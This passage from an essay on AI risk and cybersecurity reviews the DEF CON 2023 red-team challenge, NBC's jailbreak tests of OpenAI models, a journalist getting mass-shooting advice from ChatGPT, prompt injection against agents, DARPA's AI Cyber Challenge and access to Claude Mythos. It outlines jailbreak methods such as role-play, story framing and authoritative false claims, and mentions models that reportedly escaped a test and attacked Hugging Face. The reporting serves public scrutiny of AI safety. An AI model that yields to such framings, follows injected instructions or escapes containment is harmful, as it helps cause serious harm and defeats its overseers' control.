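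Collier and Hubinger disagree less about present systems than their conclusions suggest, because Hubinger also thinks the risk from current models is low. He worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Whether extinction within a decade is plausible therefore depends mostly on whether superintelligence arrives in that time and whether anyone can control it. Collier's experience reporting on hackers doesn't help much with either question.

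Ruling something out because one can't picture it is also risky. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't foresee the winning moves but can still expect to lose. Collier dismissed claims about AI hacking for years before the evidence changed his mind. If people wrongly dismissed the risk of extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

His distinction between collapse and extinction is still reasonable. Killing everyone would mean reaching people on remote islands, in submarines and in shelters, many of whom could survive a disaster that destroyed every large city. Survivors might eventually rebuild, so the difference matters a great deal for the long-term future, but it is little comfort about the next ten years. Someone who accepts that AI could cause mass death and end civilisation already has a strong reason to want the companies building it to prove that they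 can control it.

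## Whether AI companies can secure their products and help defenders

AI companies can't yet promise that their chatbots will refuse every dangerous request. Anthropic has argued that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The company tries to ensure that any jailbreak works on only a narrow set of requests or takes a lot of resources to produce. Outsiders can test how well a company has done this, and the first large public test took place in 2023.

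### The DEF CON challenge

At the August 2023 DEF CON conference, where Collier appeared on the transport security panel, 2,244 people tried to make eight LLMs misbehave. The models came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each contestant had 50 minutes and a list of 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. CyberScoop reported that contestants tried to extract stored credit card numbers, produce political misinformation and get a model to claim it was sentient. KQED reported that anyone could take part because contestants attacked with words instead of code.

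The most successful methods looked much like ordinary use, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Contestants asked a model to play a role or write a story, or spoke with authority about a subject until the model agreed with something false. A company can't simply block these requests, because novelists and teachers make them too.

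The contestants produced more than 17,000 conversations, about seven or eight each. These were enough to show which methods worked on LLMs in general, but not which company's model was safest, because the organisers did not label the conversations by company and the products were not comparable. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. A 50-minute session also reveals little about what a patient attacker could do in a month. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the organisers set a harder goal for a follow-up challenge, in which contestants had to find flaws missing from a model's model card, a published summary of what the model is meant to do.

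### NBC's jailbreak tests

In October 2025, NBC published tests that compared individual models. Its journalists used a single jailbreak prompt, which they kept secret, to ask OpenAI's models for help with weapons and other serious harms. The AI Incident Database's copy of NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) has no byline, so Collier's part in the tests is unconfirmed.

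| Model | How people could use it | Harmful requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| oss-20b and oss-120b | Free download (open-weight) | 243 of 250 (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, after reaching the GPT-5 message limit | 49% |
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 |

NBC did not give the number of attempts behind the figures for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, so it is hard to know how precise they are. For GPT-5, the jailbreak failed in all 20 attempts. If it worked on a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.14. At 95 percent confidence, then, the true success rate could be as high as about 14 percent. This calculation treats the attempts as independent and applies only to NBC's prompt.

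GPT-5 was still clearly harder to trick than GPT-5-mini. A model that complied 49 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 700,000 chance of refusing 20 times in a row.

But GPT-5's resistance gave ChatGPT only limited protection. ChatGPT could switch free users to GPT-5-mini after 10 messages in five hours, and paying Plus users after 160 messages in three hours. An attacker with a free account could therefore reach the weaker model within minutes by sending 10 messages.

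The open-weight models are a more lasting problem. OpenAI can repair a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Abdullahi (2025) noted in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* that open-weight models are harder to update after release. Users can also customise them, often bypassing some of the safeguards, so a fix for NBC's prompt would not have made them safe.

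Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok refused when NBC tried the same prompt with questions about weapons. This is only weak evidence that they were safer overall, since a different prompt might have worked on them.

NBC sent its findings to OpenAI, which in August had invited reports of vulnerabilities. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates the company's usage policies, and that OpenAI constantly refines its models and regularly holds events to find such weaknesses. The threat of losing a ChatGPT account won't deter someone planning a mass killing. The other two points are more reasonable, but NBC wrote that OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the problem in several of the models. OpenAI had also said that o4-mini passed its "most rigorous safety program" before release, which suggests that the programme missed a weakness that journalists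 could find.

It is less clear whether the answers would have helped a real attacker. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed 10 of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. Batalis also pointed out that scientists publish detailed methods so others can repeat their work, and that anyone can find these methods with a search engine.

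Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives beyond what people could get without it. In spring 2025, Anthropic commissioned a study in which two groups of eight to ten people with no relevant experience had two days to plan how to make or acquire a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other could use Claude Opus 4. Neither produced a plan that would clearly cause mass casualties, but the group with Claude did better. The groups were too small to measure uplift precisely. Both findings are more than a year old, and they become less reassuring as models improve.

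Later reports suggest that ChatGPT's safeguards remained uneven. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn even though its employees kept finding problematic answers. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, and some got guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. If this account is right, failures like those in NBC's tests also happened in real use.

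In April 2026 a journalist at Mother Jones (2026) opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to plan a mass shooting. The chatbot resisted at first, then gave extensive advice during a conversation of about 20 minutes before it stopped cooperating. This shows that a safeguard can fail partway through a conversation even if it works at the start and the end, though one conversation can't establish how often this happens.

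### AI toys and agents

A toy that gives a child disturbing answers has failed a much easier test than the one NBC set for ChatGPT, because the child isn't trying to get around its safeguards. In November 2026, NBC reported that the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat marketed for children as young as three, had described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail. *AI-Powered "Safe Roleplay" Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026), which does not name NBC's reporters, says that other toys switched from English to Mandarin without warning or struggled to spell "apple". NBC had reached almost the same conclusions about AI toys the year before.

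After NBC contacted them, Walmart, Target and Macy's promised to remove the cat from their online stores. Amazon, which had sold it to NBC, did not reply and was still offering it on 17 November. Six days later Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, joined more than 150 other organisations and experts in asking Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children.

Fairplay said that by 3 December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Contixo. Amazon said sellers of AI toys must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). NBC does not deserve all the credit, because the consumer group PIRG had also published tests of seven AI toys. Fairplay's Rachel Franz said a few toys had "slipped through the cracks" and that it was unclear how Amazon would decide what to approve.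 Even so, public testing worked quickly here because a few large shops control much of the market.

AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which can harm users who have done nothing wrong. An LLM receives its user's instructions and the web page it is reading as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Internet security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), said in a July draft on AI security policy that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely, because anything they read from a third party could be malicious.

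Companies can still limit the damage. An assistant that can read email but can't send it won't forward a user's messages to a thief, even if it finds instructions to do so. The banking agents in the Axios story that Collier criticised would be safer with similar limits, but less useful.

### Software that repairs software

The same AI skills that threaten a network can also help protect it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to find out how much of this protective work AI could do without human help. Teams built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for vulnerabilities, tried to confirm that each one was real, and wrote patches. The organisers had planted flaws in the code so they could score the results.

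At the final in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. The planted flaws are a somewhat artificial test, since the organisers chose them, but the systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted. An average task cost about $152, far less than a security firm would charge for a similar review. Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won the $4 million first prize.

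Less than a year later, the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking and fixing them. CyberHoot's *Claude Mythos Opened Pandora's Box. Project Glasswing Is Racing to Close It* (2026) quotes a May update from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the update, progress in software security now depended on how quickly people could "verify, disclose, and patch" the many vulnerabilities AI was finding. DARPA's contest had scored automatic patches, but the owner of a hospital system still has to check that a patch won't stop the machines from working.

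### Who gets access to Mythos

When Anthropic decided in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from the public, it gave about 50 partners a head start on the flaws the model could find. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, explains why this mattered in Joyce Cyber's *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*. Mythos could produce a working demonstration of an attack on the first try more than 80 percent of the time, and it had found decades-old flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

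Collier covered the decision in an NBC story called "The Vulnpocalypse", described here from a hostile review on the security blog flyingpenguin. *America Prepares as Anthropic Mythos is 100X More Deadly Than Martian Death* accuses him of using cybersecurity vendors to stoke fear that hackers with AI would crash financial systems, lock up hospitals and shut down water plants. The blogger considered the story a repeat of the article that the film *WarGames* inspired in 1983, when the worry was teenagers with modems.

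The criticism of his sources is fair if all of them had something to sell. The comparison with 1983 is less convincing now. By late August, Axios was reporting a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on US water systems that used a script apparently written by AI.

The jailbreak tests strengthen Anthropic's case for restricting access. No company can make a model refuse every criminal and help every defender, so selling one to anyone who wants it is risky. A request to find the flaws in a hospital's network looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital or from a ransomware gang. Choosing the customers is cruder than teaching a model to refuse, but it doesn't depend on the model correctly inferring each user's intent.

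It also leaves out many people who need help. In September 2026, Collier reported that security experts felt shut out of AI companies' safety plans. Others had already made similar complaints. Joyce welcomed protecting products that nearly everyone relies on, such as those from Apple, Microsoft and Google, but warned that Glasswing would do little for "the rest of the internet", which has a lot of old and neglected software.

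At a panel in June, Vaibhav Garg of the internet provider Comcast argued that private companies should not settle questions of such public interest alone. He wanted a public and transparent process like the one the industry developed in the 1990s for disclosing vulnerabilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Otherwise, he said, companies might overlook organisations essential to protecting infrastructure.

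Restrictions may help only for a short time. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the same panel that China was three to six months behind and that adversaries would have the technology within months whatever the United States did. A new executive order required a 30-day government review before AI companies could share new models even with trusted partners. Amy Robertson of MITRE thought 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems, but not enough for defenders to respond to them.

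Some of these points weigh against wider access. Garg also noted that an organisation has to run the model, check its findings, decide what to fix first and install the patches, and many can't. Giving Mythos to a small rural phone company with no security staff might produce a long list of flaws that nobody repairs. If a thief got the list, the company would be worse off. Robertson advised giving early access to people who could act on the findings and share what they learned.

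The August open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, contains much of what the critics wanted. The signatories asked AI companies to provide "responsible model access", funding, training and hands-on help, especially for infrastructure operators with small budgets. They asked governments to expand trusted access programmes faster and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable defensive AI. They also wrote that "no single company should control the future". Hands-on help is the most useful of these proposals because it addresses the shortage of people who can install patches.

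But as Axios noted, the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and named no specific investments. The AI companies among them could have widened access to their own models without waiting for anyone else. Their letter came a month after OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, and The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) presented it as a sign of growing fear about whether AI companies can fully control their models. The signatories called for monitoring AI agents and making them traceable, but did not promise to contain their own models better during tests.

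The companies have a good case for giving defenders a short head start, but a weaker case for deciding alone which defenders get it. They know what their models can do, but they are less likely than independent security experts to know which water utility runs an unsupported control system or which volunteer maintains code that thousands of hospitals use.

Governments could make the problem worse by punishing companies for models that find vulnerabilities. In June, after Amazon reported a problem with an Anthropic model, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, said she had seen the findings and they involved prompts meant for defensive work. Other security experts warned that companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders already use. Attackers could still use open-weight models.
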